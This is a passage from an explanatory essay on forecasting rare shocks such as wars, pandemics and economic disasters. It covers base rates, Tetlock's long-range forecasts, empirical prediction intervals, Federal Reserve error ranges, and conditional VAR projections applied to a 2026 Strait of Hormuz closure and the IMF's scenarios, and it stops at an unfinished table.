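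Their evidence is weaker for large wars. Among wars above the median size, with more than 4,178 soldiers killed, the probability of a chance result rises to about 0.03. Above about 30,000 killed, the evidence becomes ambiguous and in some versions points against a decline. Spagat and colleagues show that even at the median threshold, their test has less than an even chance of detecting a real slowdown of 30%, which makes the question hard to settle.

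Other statisticians have looked for the dates at which the pattern changed. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) found changes around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and around the 1830s and 1994. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) found some evidence of a decline from 1947. A Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) review of Braumoeller's book accepts that conflicts have not steadily become less frequent but calls his case for an unchanging distribution of war sizes "weak and confused". Braumoeller failed to reject the hypothesis that war sizes followed the same distribution before and after the Second World War, but this is weak evidence that the distribution stayed the same, because there are so few large wars to compare.

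The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Clauset's test can rule out only a dramatic change after 1945, and Spagat and colleagues find a fall of about 40% in wars of all sizes. If the very largest wars became rarer by the same proportion, the chance of another war on the scale of the Second World War would be 3.3% per decade instead of 5.5%. A forecaster who cannot decide between the camps can use a figure in between, since the two estimates are not far apart.

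### Pandemics and economic disasters

The best-known long-run estimate for pandemics comes from Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*. They assembled data on large epidemics over four centuries and measured the intensity of each as deaths divided by the world's population and by the epidemic's duration. Like war deaths, these intensities have a heavy tail. According to Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought*, the team used only outbreaks without any known medical intervention and put the chance of a pandemic with an impact like that of Covid-19 at 2% a year, which makes 18% over ten years.

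Marani and colleagues estimate that a pandemic as intense as the 1918 influenza now occurs once every 400 years on average, with a 95% interval of 332 to 489 years. The rate has varied more over time than that interval suggests. In a conference version of the work, they estimate that the yearly probability of such a pandemic has ranged from 0.27% to 1.75% since 1600. By their account, a forecaster who used the average for the whole period would overestimate the present risk and might underestimate the future risk. They calculate that environmental change, which brings people into contact with more animal diseases, could raise the yearly probability of extreme epidemics up to threefold in the coming decades. For a pandemic like that of 1918, a tripling would raise the ten-year chance from 2.5% to about 7%.

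Later estimates for a pandemic like Covid-19 are somewhat higher. *The Next Pandemic Could Come Soon and Be Deadlier* (Smitham and Glassman, 2021), written for the think tank Center for Global Development, gives a chance of 2.5% to 3.3% a year, based on computer simulations of outbreaks. In 2023 the health analytics company Airfinity put the chance at 27.5% over ten years, or about 3.2% a year. It estimated that the ten-year chance would drop to 8.1% if vaccines were available within 100 days of discovering a new pathogen. Past epidemics occurred without vaccines this fast, so medical progress is a good reason to lower a rate based on counting them.

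Economists count disasters by country. In 2006 Robert Barro defined a disaster as a fall of at least 15% in output per person from peak to trough. He found 60 of them in the 20th-century records of 35 countries, which gives each country a 1.7% chance per year. The average fall was 29%. Barro and José Ursúa later lowered the threshold to 10% and used longer records, which roughly doubled the rate. *On the Size Distribution of Macroeconomic Disasters* (Barro and Jin, 2011) found that a power law fits the sizes of these disasters well.

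A rate estimated from the last century may not apply to a particular country today. *Measuring Macroeconomic Tail Risk* (Marfè and Pénasse, 2024) estimates how the risk of economic disaster varies over time, using a wide range of data on 42 countries from 1900 to 2020. The estimates move with asset prices and help to predict stock returns, which suggests that they reflect a risk investors also worry about.

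Forecasters without such a model can adjust a base rate by estimating how much more often a current warning sign appears before disasters than at other times. If a certain kind of diplomatic crisis is twice as common in decades that lead to war as in decades that do not, seeing one doubles the odds of war, which raises a base rate of 11.5% to 21%. Forecasters can adjust too far if they forget that the past had crises too. Every decade seems unusually tense to the people living through it, and the base rate already includes the wars that grew out of earlier tensions.

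### Shocks that arrive together

Disaster rates for separate countries are hard to combine because disasters often strike many countries at once. Barro's 60 disasters bunched around the two world wars and the Great Depression. If 35 countries each had an independent 1.7% annual risk, at least one would enter a disaster in 45% of years. Because of the bunching, there were more quiet years than independence implies, and a few years were much worse.

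One kind of shock can also cause another. Troop movements in the First World War helped to spread the 1918 influenza, and the invasion of Ukraine raised energy prices across Europe. Suppose a major war and a depression each have a 20% chance of happening over a decade. The chance of a depression could be 60% if the war happens and 10% if it does not.

| | If the risks were independent | With the link between them |
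|---|---|---|
| Neither happens | 64% | 72% |
| Exactly one happens | 32% | 16% |
| Both happen | 4% | 12% |

Multiplying the separate rates makes a calm decade look less likely than it is and the worst case look only a third as likely as it is. The same holds for longer lists of shocks, so the 45% chance of a decade without any of four independent shocks would be higher if the four tended to occur together.

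Forecasters can partly account for linked events by counting them as one. Cirillo and Taleb treat the attack on Pearl Harbor and the Battle of France as parts of a single war, as historians do, and find that large conflicts grouped this way have occurred at random over the last 500 years. When the shocks are of different kinds, forecasters need to estimate the chance of the second given the first. They usually rely on judgement for this because history offers few cases.

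### Does judgement beat the base rate?

The experts in Philip Tetlock's original study had trouble beating a simple extrapolation of base rates when they forecast changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Most of those forecasts looked no more than five years ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored a smaller set that reached 25 years ahead. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and back the claim with a test explosion. In 1997, 34 forecasters answered the same question and also estimated which borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

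The researchers compared the forecasters with two mechanical rules. One always predicted no change, and the other assigned every country the rate at which change actually occurred, which nobody could have known beforehand. These are the Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts (lower is better).

| Event | Share that occurred | Predict no change | Predict the base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
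|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New declared nuclear power | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border change or secession | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation were better than non-specialists at distinguishing countries that would go nuclear within 25 years from those that would not. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did and 9% to the others, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. Specialist knowledge made no difference in forecasting border changes. Both groups gave about 40% to borders that changed and 14% to borders that did not. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that this is because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while the politics of secession follows no comparable rules.

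The result rests on very few events. The 12% comes from five successes in 42 questions, and those five represent only three countries, because both surveys asked about Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a chance, and they admit to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, attributes the good scores to both easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters. Few important forecasting questions are as easy as these. Even 25 years ahead, the specialists gave a country that later went nuclear a higher probability than one that did not in about 97% of random pairs.

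Forecasters also misjudged how risk accumulates. A steady risk of 20% over five years implies 36% over ten and 67% over 25. Most people who began with 10% or more raised their later forecasts by less than a steady risk would imply. Applying the Poisson formula to a base rate avoids this mistake.

Forecasters who give a rare disaster the lowest probability score best until it happens, so a good record on the rarest shocks is weak evidence of skill. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. A prior worth half an event, updated on the 52 years without nuclear use since 1945, would have given 8%. No nuclear war occurred, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if one had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have had an average Brier score of 0.85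 and the others 0.73, which means the others would have scored better.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has the same limitation. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Some were specialists and others were "superforecasters", who had excellent records in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows that the resolved questions covered short-term matters such as renewable energy, bioweapons and AI benchmarks. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, to an AI system reaching gold-medal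 standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. None of the catastrophes central to the tournament had occurred, so the low forecasts for them remain untested.

At the end of 2019, a planner who counted the four influenza pandemics since 1900 would have estimated a 30% chance of another pandemic within ten years. Experts had also recognised the general danger. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned of a respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people. Forecasters did worse once the outbreak had begun. Scott Alexander recounts in *A Failure, But Not of Prediction* (2020) that on 20 February 2020, superforecasters gave only a 3% chance that the world would have more than 200,000 cases a month later, but cases did exceed that number.

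Before the invasion of Ukraine, the best forecasts came from people with secret information. In early December 2021, the *Washington Post* reported that US intelligence expected a Russian offensive with as many as 175,000 troops early in the new year. A base rate for wars between two particular neighbours would have given a far weaker warning. But not all intelligence services expected an invasion. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that his country's services had thought the toll of an invasion would deter Russia. Forecasting further ahead was harder for everyone. The Russian–Ukrainian border was among those in the 1997 survey that later changed, and forecasters gave the borders in that group an average chance of changing of about 40%.

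Warnings before the 2026 Iran war were vaguer. In 1997 one of Tetlock's forecasters named Iran among the countries with the means to build a bomb and expected Israel and the United States to make building one difficult. The IMF warned about geopolitical tensions in January 2026, weeks before the fighting began. Neither statement gave a probability of war, so neither can be scored against a base rate, though both look perceptive now.

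## Using past forecast errors to allow for shocks

Forecasters can also allow for shocks without specifying any. They measure how far earlier forecasts missed and use those errors to set the width of a range around the new forecast, which statisticians call an empirical prediction interval. The errors include the effects of any shock that struck during the periods those forecasts covered, even if nobody had anticipated it.

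### From old misses to a new range

The forecaster compares old forecasts of the same quantity with the outcomes and groups the errors by horizon (how far ahead each forecast was made), because errors are usually larger at longer horizons. The forecaster then uses the spread of the errors at each horizon as the range around the new forecast for that horizon.

Suppose an electricity agency has made eight forecasts of demand three years ahead, and actual demand differed from the forecasts by +2%, −1%, +3%, −4%, +1%, −5%, 0% and +4%. The squares of these errors average 9, so the root-mean-square error is 3%. If the new forecast is 500 terawatt-hours, adding and subtracting 3% gives a range of 485 to 515. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 68% of outcomes should fall within this range and about 95% within twice that margin, between 470 and 530.

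The agency could use the past errors directly instead of assuming they follow a bell curve. Leaving out the largest miss in each direction gives a range of −4% to +3%, or 480 to 515, which covers six of the eight errors. But a range built this way cannot extend beyond the worst miss on record.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes a reference case that assumes current laws and regulations stay in place. The errors in past reference cases include the effects of new laws, recessions and wars. A range built from those errors is therefore close to an overall forecast, although it is still centred on a figure that assumes no change in the law.

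### A test on energy forecasts

Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, tested the method on 18 quantities from the EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook*, including oil prices, coal production and electricity sales. They built ranges from forecast errors up to 2002 and tested them on the outlooks of 2003 to 2014, mainly at horizons of two to nine years. They scored each forecast on how close its probability was to the outcome, which for a single-number forecast is the size of the error.

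A bell curve as wide as the past errors scored best for nine of the 18 quantities. For three others, the best was a bell curve based on how much the quantity itself had changed over periods of the same length, which is useful for a forecaster with no track record. Ranges copied directly from the past errors scored best for the remaining six.

The EIA also publishes high and low scenarios, but on average only 14% of outcomes fell between the highest and the lowest. The EIA intends these scenarios to show how sensitive the results are to a few assumptions, and it attaches no probabilities to them. Anyone who read them as a likely range would have greatly underestimated the uncertainty.

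The test covers only one agency and about 30 outlooks. Kaack and colleagues also warn that extreme errors are frequent in energy forecasting, so a bell curve may underestimate how often they occur.

### The Federal Reserve's ranges

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has published error ranges with its economic projections since 2007, and its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) still has a box on forecast uncertainty. Reifschneider and Tulip (2017) explain the method in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*. The Fed takes the past 20 years of forecasts from six sources, including its own staff, the Congressional Budget Office and two surveys of private forecasters. For each horizon, it calculates each source's root-mean-square error and averages the six results. The published range is the current projection plus or minus that average, and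 it should cover about 70% of outcomes.

For the years 1996 to 2015, the typical error for unemployment was 0.1 percentage points in forecasts made late in the same year and about 2 points in those made three years ahead. As the horizon lengthened, errors levelled off at about 2 points for economic growth and about 1 point for inflation. At the longer horizons, the errors were larger than the normal variation in the figures, so always predicting the average would have been about as accurate.

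These ranges are much wider than the disagreement among forecasters. In October 2007, Fed policymakers' forecasts for growth in 2009 ran from 2.0% to 2.8%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Central Tendencies and Ranges of Economic Projections*. The economy shrank by 0.2% in 2009, according to a figure published later (Federal Reserve, 2014). Even an error range of about 2.2 percentage points on each side, which took the financial crisis into account, would have reached down only to 0.3% growth.

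Using six sources adds little more information than using one, because Reifschneider and Tulip found that different forecasters' errors typically had correlations of 0.85 to 0.98. They also found that the share of errors within the ranges was reasonably close to the expected 68% at most horizons. But they used the same errors to set the ranges, so this is a weaker test than the one on energy forecasts, which used later data.

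### How one episode sets the width

As with average death tolls from violence, the width of the range depends heavily on whether a short record includes a large shock. Suppose a forecaster's typical error is 1 point in ordinary years and 5 points in a crisis, and a crisis comes in one year out of 50 on average. The correct root-mean-square error is then 1.2 points. About two thirds of 20-year records would include no crisis and give an error of 1.0. A record with one crisis would give 1.5. Reifschneider and Tulip acknowledge that they implicitly assume in their own estimates that a crisis like that of 2007–09 happens every 20 years.

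Including a crisis in the error record widens the middle of the forecast but leaves very little probability at the extremes, so the wider range does not describe a crisis either. Under a bell curve with a typical error of 1.5 points, a miss of 5 points or more has a chance of about one in 1,300, even though the record used to fit the curve contains one such miss in 20 years.

The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025) bases its ranges on forecast errors from 2005 to 2024, a period that includes the pandemic. The table compares these ranges with those based on errors from 1996 to 2015. Both sets are for forecasts made around the middle of the year and are in percentage points.

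| Forecast of | Same year | Next year | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.4, then 0.9 | 1.3, then 1.4 | 1.8, then 1.9 |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.8, then 1.0 | 1.0, then 1.7 | 1.0, then 1.4 |
| Economic growth | 1.4, then 1.7 | 2.1, then 1.8 | 2.2, then 2.2 |

The same-year range for unemployment more than doubled, and a single error of roughly 3.6 points among 20 could cause that on its own. If the error came from 2020, forecasters made it after the pandemic had begun, by misjudging how fast the labour market would recover. The ranges for unemployment two years ahead hardly changed, because the earlier record already included the financial crisis. The next-year range for growth narrowed.

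The Fed replaces the oldest year in the record with the newest, so the financial crisis will drop out by 2030 and the first year of the pandemic will drop out in 2041. Unless new shocks replace them, the ranges will then shrink even if the world has become no safer. A longer record would be steadier, but it would include years when the economy was easier or harder to predict than it is now. Forecast errors fell substantially in the mid-1980s, for example.

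To make up for this, the Fed asks its policymakers whether uncertainty is higher or lower than in the past 20 years, then subtracts the share who answer "lower" from the share who answer "higher". For growth, the result was 0.76 in October 2007, just before the recession, but only 0.24 in December 2019, just before the pandemic. By June 2020 it was 1, because every policymaker considered uncertainty higher than usual. In 2007 policymakers had noticed trouble building in the financial system, but in 2019 they had no comparable warning of a new virus.

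### How errors grow with the horizon

Few organisations have published 20-year forecasts for long enough to have a useful record of errors. Researchers can create one by hindcasting, or applying a fixed forecasting rule to old data as if the later data did not exist. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) hindcast the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, and obtained 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

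Their rule extends the average yearly change of the recent past. They assume that the logarithm of the cost follows a random walk with drift, so each year's change is a steady trend plus a random shock, and no shock ever wears off. If the yearly shocks have standard deviation K and the forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes, the expected squared error after τ years is

K² × (τ + τ²/m).

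The τ inside the brackets comes from the new shocks that accumulate each year. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated trend, which grows with each year the forecaster extends the trend. With ten years of data, the typical error is 1.05K after one year, 4.5K after ten and 7.7K after twenty. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the data record, and the trend term is larger at longer horizons. In a 20-year forecast based on five years of data, uncertainty about the trend therefore matters more than the shocks still to come.

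The hindcast errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond could match them by assuming that a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next. Solar panel prices had fallen by about 10% a year, and with this assumption Farmer and Lafond put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. If each year's shock were independent, the same figures would give about 1%.

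Farmer and Lafond did not model the structural breaks in these data, but the errors include their effects, and the trends were still consistent enough to be useful. However, a real forecaster's record would be worse. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole period, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the start of the period could not have known which to leave out. The remaining 53 technologies also do not provide 53 independent chances to observe a world war, which would affect many of them at once. Only one of the series, for American milk, is longer than 40 years.

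Some hindcasts leave out part of the uncertainty by design. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tests a rule that predicts costs from cumulative production, using the production that actually followed. The resulting errors are therefore those of a conditional forecast. If a war closed factories, these errors would not include the failure to forecast the fall in production.

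### When the long-run mean shifts

Forecasters who centre an error range on the forecast assume that future misses will fall on both sides of it, but after a structural break the misses may all fall on the same side. Michael Clements and David Hendry, in *Forecasting Non-Stationary Economic Time Series* (1999), identify shifts in the long-run mean as the main cause of systematic forecast failure. Many economic models pull each forecast back towards a mean estimated from old data, even after the true mean has moved.

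In a model, unemployment might have a long-run mean of 5% and close a fifth of any gap from that mean each year. If the actual mean rises to 7%, unemployment starts moving towards 7% while the model still forecasts a return to 5%. Each one-year forecast is then 0.4 points too low, a fifth of the 2-point shift, until someone re-estimates the model. A forecast far into the future is too low by the whole 2 points.

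The simplest correction adds the latest error to the next forecast:

corrected forecast for next year = model's forecast for next year + (this year's outcome − model's forecast for this year).

Once the break has shown up in an error, the correction removes the repeated 0.4-point miss, but it also carries this year's random noise into next year's forecast. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the typical error after a break is 0.50 points without the correction and 0.42 with it. When there has been no break, the correction raises the typical error from 0.30 to 0.42. The correction therefore reduces the typical error only if the repeated miss is larger than the standard deviation of the noise.

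Clements, Hendry and Jennifer Castle call forecasting methods that adapt in this way robust. They include the method that would have cut the errors in British productivity forecasts by two thirds. Robust methods do not foresee a break or reduce the first forecast error after it. They also help less at long range. To correct the distant forecast in the example, the forecaster has to multiply the latest error by five, which turns 0.3 points of noise in that error into 1.5 points.

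Correcting a forecast for the average error over many years often fails. In the energy test, shifting the official forecast by the median past error made it worse for most quantities. Repeating the latest value, one of the most robust methods, beat the official forecast for ten of the 18 quantities. Kaack and colleagues attribute this to changes of trend in the test decade, such as electricity sales levelling off, so it may not hold in other decades.

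Interest rates are a harder case. From 1996 to 2015, forecasts of short-term US rates about three years ahead were too high by 1.8 percentage points on average, and forecasters had been overpredicting rates since the mid-1980s. Reifschneider and Tulip think the fall in the economy's long-run interest rate, which may have been as much as 3 percentage points over 25 years, explains only a modest part of the errors, because forecasters did gradually lower their long-run expectations. They leave the Fed's ranges centred on its projections because forecasters should learn from their mistakes, which seems optimistic after three decades of errors in the same direction.

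### What to do with the data of 2020

A few months of pandemic data were so extreme that they could distort any model estimated from them. Economists usually use a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts several economic series from their own and each other's recent values. Estimation minimizes the sum of squared errors, so a month with a shock ten times the normal size has as much influence as a hundred ordinary months.

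In *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic* (2021), Frank Schorfheide and Dongho Song left their model of 11 US series unchanged and excluded the crisis months when estimating it. The model did poorly in the second quarter of 2020, but its later forecasts were about as good as the median professional forecaster's.

In *How to Estimate a Vector Autoregression after March 2020* (2022), Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri kept the pandemic months in the data but let the size of the shocks jump in March, April and May 2020 and then decline at a rate estimated from the data. A month in which shocks are ten times the normal size gets a hundredth of the normal weight, so it hardly affects the estimated relations between variables. They found that dropping the pandemic months is acceptable for estimating those relations but greatly understates the uncertainty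 of forecasts made soon afterwards.

Suppose shocks are five times their normal size and the excess over normal shrinks by a fifth each month. Shocks would still be about twice their normal size after six months, and about 1.3 times after a year. A forecaster who dropped the pandemic data would have published forecast ranges of normal width during the pandemic, when shocks were still much larger than normal.

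The two treatments give nearly the same forecast ten years ahead. If the jump in volatility is temporary, the extra uncertainty about new shocks fades long before then, and neither model includes any probability of another pandemic. Treating 2020 as ordinary data would keep the ranges wide permanently, but it would also distort the estimated relations between the series. It is better to estimate those relations without the extreme months and then add the risk of a new pandemic separately, using a yearly rate.

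### Borrowing the size of a shock from similar episodes

Adding a risk separately requires an estimate of how much damage the shock would do. The series being forecast may have no similar shock in its history, but other series may. *Minimizing post-shock forecasting error through aggregation of outside information* (Lin and Eck, 2020) proposes a method for forecasting just after a shock, before its effect is visible. The forecaster collects other series that went through similar shocks, estimates how far each one jumped, and adds the average jump to the ordinary forecast.

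In a simulated example with 40 comparison series, the true effect of the shock was 9.21 and the average effect in the comparison series was 10.22. Adding that average to the forecast reduced the part of the error due to the shock from 9.21 to about 1. Lin and Eck also applied the method to the share price of the oil company ConocoPhillips, which fell sharply on 9 March 2020. The adjusted forecasts were much better than the unadjusted one.

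The adjustment works best when similar shocks have similar effects. Suppose a kind of war lowers output by 8% on average, with a standard deviation of 6 points between wars. A forecaster who ignores the effect will typically miss by 10 points. Subtracting the average effect of five earlier wars from the forecast reduces the typical miss to 6.6 points. Most of the remaining error comes from variation between wars, which averaging more wars would not remove. If the average effect were only 2%, the same adjustment would make the forecast slightly worse.

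Lin and Eck also give more weight to the episodes that most resemble the present one. This works only if the present case lies within the range of the earlier ones. A war that halted Taiwan's chip production would fall outside that range, because no earlier war has removed most of the world's supply of advanced chips. Forecasters would have to extrapolate from milder shortages. They should also include episodes that turned out to be harmless, because a list of remembered shocks consists mostly of very damaging ones, and its average will be too high.

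## Building a forecast for the case in which a shock occurs

Averaging the effects of earlier shocks gives a forecaster one number, such as the likely fall in an oil company's share price. But readers usually want consistent figures for what a shock would do to growth, inflation and interest rates together. Economists produce these by conditional projection, in which they estimate a model of many variables that move together, fix the future path of one, and use the model to work out the others.

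Forecasters urgently needed this method in 2026. Iran responded to US and Israeli attacks on 28 February by closing the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and gas, according to Investment Executive's *IMF expects world economy to grow a sluggish 3% this year* (2026). Nobody knew when the strait would reopen, but forecasters could still work out the effects of a short or long closure.

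### From an oil price to everything else

The usual model is a vector autoregression. Its forecast has two parts: the path the economy would take with no further surprises, and the effects of future random disturbances. In an ordinary forecast, those disturbances average zero. For oil to cost more than the ordinary forecast predicts, some of them must differ from zero, and many combinations would produce the required price. The forecaster picks the most likely combination, which is the one with the smallest sum of squares if the disturbances follow a normal distribution.

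In plain notation, the calculation is

z = Cᵀ(CCᵀ)⁻¹g

forecast of the other variables = ordinary forecast + Dz.

The gap between the fixed path and the ordinary forecast is g, and z is the list of disturbances needed to close it, measured in standard deviations. C is how much each disturbance moves the fixed variable, D is how much it moves the others, and the raised T swaps rows and columns. If the forecaster fixes only one value, each disturbance equals its effect on that value times the gap, divided by the sum of all the squared effects.

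Suppose two kinds of disturbance affect the oil price. A one-standard-deviation rise in world demand raises the oil price by 8% and growth by 0.5 points. A one-standard-deviation loss of supply raises the oil price by 6% and lowers growth by 0.3 points. The forecaster wants to know what happens if oil costs 20% more than expected. The squared price effects add up to 64 + 36 = 100, so the most likely combination is a demand disturbance of 8 × 20/100 = 1.6 standard deviations and a supply disturbance of 6 × 20/100 = 1.2. Together they raise the oil price by 20% and growth by 0.44 points. Growth rises along with the oil price here because demand causes more of the movement in oil prices than supply does. If the forecaster knows that a loss of supply is the only cause, the loss has to be 20/6 = 3.3 standard deviations, and growth falls by 1 point.

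Forecasters can impose the assumed oil price path exactly or use it only as the centre of a range. The central forecasts for the other variables are the same either way, but an exact path narrows their ranges because it removes all uncertainty about the oil price.

### Measuring how strained a scenario is

Economists measure how far a scenario departs from ordinary conditions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the disturbances the scenario requires with their usual distribution. If the scenario shifts the averages of the disturbances but leaves their spread alone, the divergence is half the sum of the squared shifts:

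KL = (z₁² + z₂² + …) / 2.

In the example, the divergence is (1.6² + 1.2²)/2 = 2.0 when both causes contribute and 3.3²/2 = 5.6 when supply is the only cause. A value of zero would mean the scenario requires nothing unusual. The divergence is useful for comparing scenarios within one model, but it is not the probability that a scenario will happen.

### One oil price, several causes

Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer (2026), in *Conditional projection methods for large-scale Bayesian VARs*, applied the method to the closure of the strait. They estimated a model of 37 quarterly US series from 1965 to 2025. The model has ten kinds of economic shock, including demand, investment, financial, monetary policy and oil price shocks, and a disturbance specific to each series. They identified the oil price shock using a measure of news about oil supply from announcements by OPEC, the oil exporters' group.

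Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer took three future oil price paths from a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas study, each representing a longer closure than the last. The price initially jumps by the same amount in all three, then keeps rising for one more quarter in the adverse path and two more in the severe one. They ran each path several times, changing only which disturbances could cause it. These are the results for the severe path.

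| Permitted causes | Initial oil price shock (standard deviations) | Growth at first, compared with the ordinary forecast | Extra inflation at its peak | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any economic shock, or an unexplained move in the oil price | About 2 | Higher | About 1.5 points | 11.2 |
| Any of the ten economic shocks | About 3.5 | Higher | Nearly 3 points | 22.7 |
| The oil price shock alone | About 6 | Lower | About 2 points | 45.7 |

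When the forecasters left the cause open, the most likely explanation for expensive oil was an oil price shock together with a demand boom, with easier finance, more investment and more confident consumers. Growth therefore rose above the ordinary forecast, by 1 to 2.5 points at its peak, and fell below it about a year later. When they attributed the same prices to the oil price shock alone, growth fell by up to about 1 point. Median growth stayed positive, but the chance of a contraction was more than one in four in the adverse and severe paths.

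Inflation separates the cases less clearly. It was higher with the oil price shock alone than in the completely open version, but lower than with the ten economic shocks together, because a demand boom also pushes up prices.

The required shock is so large because oil price shocks account for only about 30% of the unexpected variation in the oil price. The initial jump is roughly 3.3 times the usual unexpected movement. The oil price shock has to be about 3.3 × √0.3 = 1.8 standard deviations if all the disturbances contribute, but 3.3/√0.3 = 6 standard deviations if it acts alone.

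Under a bell curve, a shock of six standard deviations or more would occur about once in a billion quarters. The strait did close, so the bell curve is a poor guide to how often such events happen. Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer also convert the divergence into the bias of a coin, and even the largest divergence corresponds to a coin that lands heads only 65% of the time. The bias is this small because the conversion spreads the divergence over all 940 disturbances in the five-year forecast, although a few oil price shocks cause most of it.

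The model is also linear, so a shock of six standard deviations has exactly six times the effect of a shock of one standard deviation. Real economies may behave differently when fuel runs short. The slower growth is also partly an assumption, because Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer distinguished the oil price shock from other shocks by requiring it to lower output and raise consumer prices at first. The data determined only the size of these initial effects.

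A forecaster who imposes a path for oil should therefore say what caused it. "If oil averages $100" is a condition about an observation, and high prices are often a sign of a strong economy, whereas "if a closed strait pushes oil to $100" describes an intervention on supply. *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (后, 2026) reports the judgement in the IMF's October outlook that price rises caused by a physical loss of supply do larger and longer-lasting damage than those caused by geopolitical risk. A forecast of AI progress "if chip prices double" would be ambiguous in the same way, since either booming demand for AI or a blockade of Taiwan could double them.

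The condition should also cover how governments and central banks respond. In Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer's main results, the central bank reacts as it usually has. They also tested an extra interest rate rise of 0.75 percentage points in the severe case. The rise lowered peak inflation by less than half a point and required a policy shock of nearly five standard deviations, which has no precedent since 1990. A model estimated from the central bank's past behavior is a poor guide if the forecaster expects the bank to act very differently.

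The method has a further weakness for long-range work. In these results, inflation returns to the ordinary forecast after about two years, as expected from a model in which the relations between variables stay fixed. A forecaster who thinks a war would change those relations permanently has to change the model's equations as well as its disturbances.

### The IMF's three cases for 2026

The IMF had to publish a world forecast about six weeks after the war began. Events were moving so fast that it had difficulty settling on consistent assumptions, so it replaced its usual baseline with a reference forecast. *Global Economy Tested Again* (2026), the first chapter of the IMF's April report, lists the assumptions for this forecast and for two worse scenarios.

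| | Reference | Adverse | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy supplies | Normal by mid-2026 | Disrupted for longer | Disrupted into 2027 |
| Oil price per barrel, 2026 and 2027 | $82, $76 | About $100, $75 | About $110, $125 |
| Gas prices in Europe and Asia | Rise by more than oil | 160% above the January forecast, mostly fading in 2027 | 200% above it through 2027 |
| Added rise in food commodity prices | None specified | 2.5% | 5% in 2026, 10% in 2027 |
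| Added rise in expected inflation by 2027 | None specified | Up to 0.5 points in advanced economies, 0.9 in emerging ones | Up to 1.0 and 1.3 points |
| Added risk premium on company borrowing | None specified | 0.5 points in advanced economies, 1.0 in emerging ones | 1.0 and 2.0 points |
| World growth, 2026 and 2027 | 3.1%, 3.2% | 2.5%, 3.0% | 2.0%, 2.2% |
| World inflation, 2026 and 2027 | 4.4%, 3.7% | 5.4%, 3.9% | 5.8%, 6.1% |

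The IMF treated China separately from the other emerging economies, assuming no rise in expected inflation there and giving Chinese companies the same risk premium as those in advanced economies. In both scenarios, governments in the other emerging economies also pay more to borrow, and central banks focus more on inflation than on output.

Much of the lost growth in these scenarios comes from factors other than oil and gas prices. In the severe scenario, growth in 2026 is 1.3 percentage points lower than the IMF forecast in January. Oil and gas prices account for 0.6 points of that, and inflation expectations and financial conditions account for the other 0.7. Energy accounts for a larger share in the adverse scenario, at over half of the 0.8 points lost in 2026.

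Comparing the columns is also difficult because the IMF used different methods to produce them. It built the reference forecast from separate projections for each country, but it calculated the scenarios' effects with a global model and subtracted them from January's forecast of 3.3%. By April, better news had raised the forecast without a war to 3.4%. Subtracting the adverse scenario's effects from that figure would give 2.6%. The difference of 0.6 points between the reference and adverse cases therefore reflects different methods and starting points as well as a longer war.

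The price assumptions also came from different dates. The reference forecast used futures prices from 10 March, while the IMF based the adverse scenario on more recent market conditions, from near the end of March. When the report came out on 14 April, the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, told reporters that the world was already somewhere between the two.

### A longer war with the same growth

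The war's disruption continued past the middle of the year. In July the IMF assumed that the strait would start to reopen that month and that conditions would be broadly normal by March 2027. In October it assumed a reopening in March 2027 and normal conditions by October 2027, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). The expected return to normal was then a year away, compared with about two months in April.

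| Forecast published | Return to normal | Oil price, 2026 | Growth, 2026 and 2027 | Inflation, 2026 and 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
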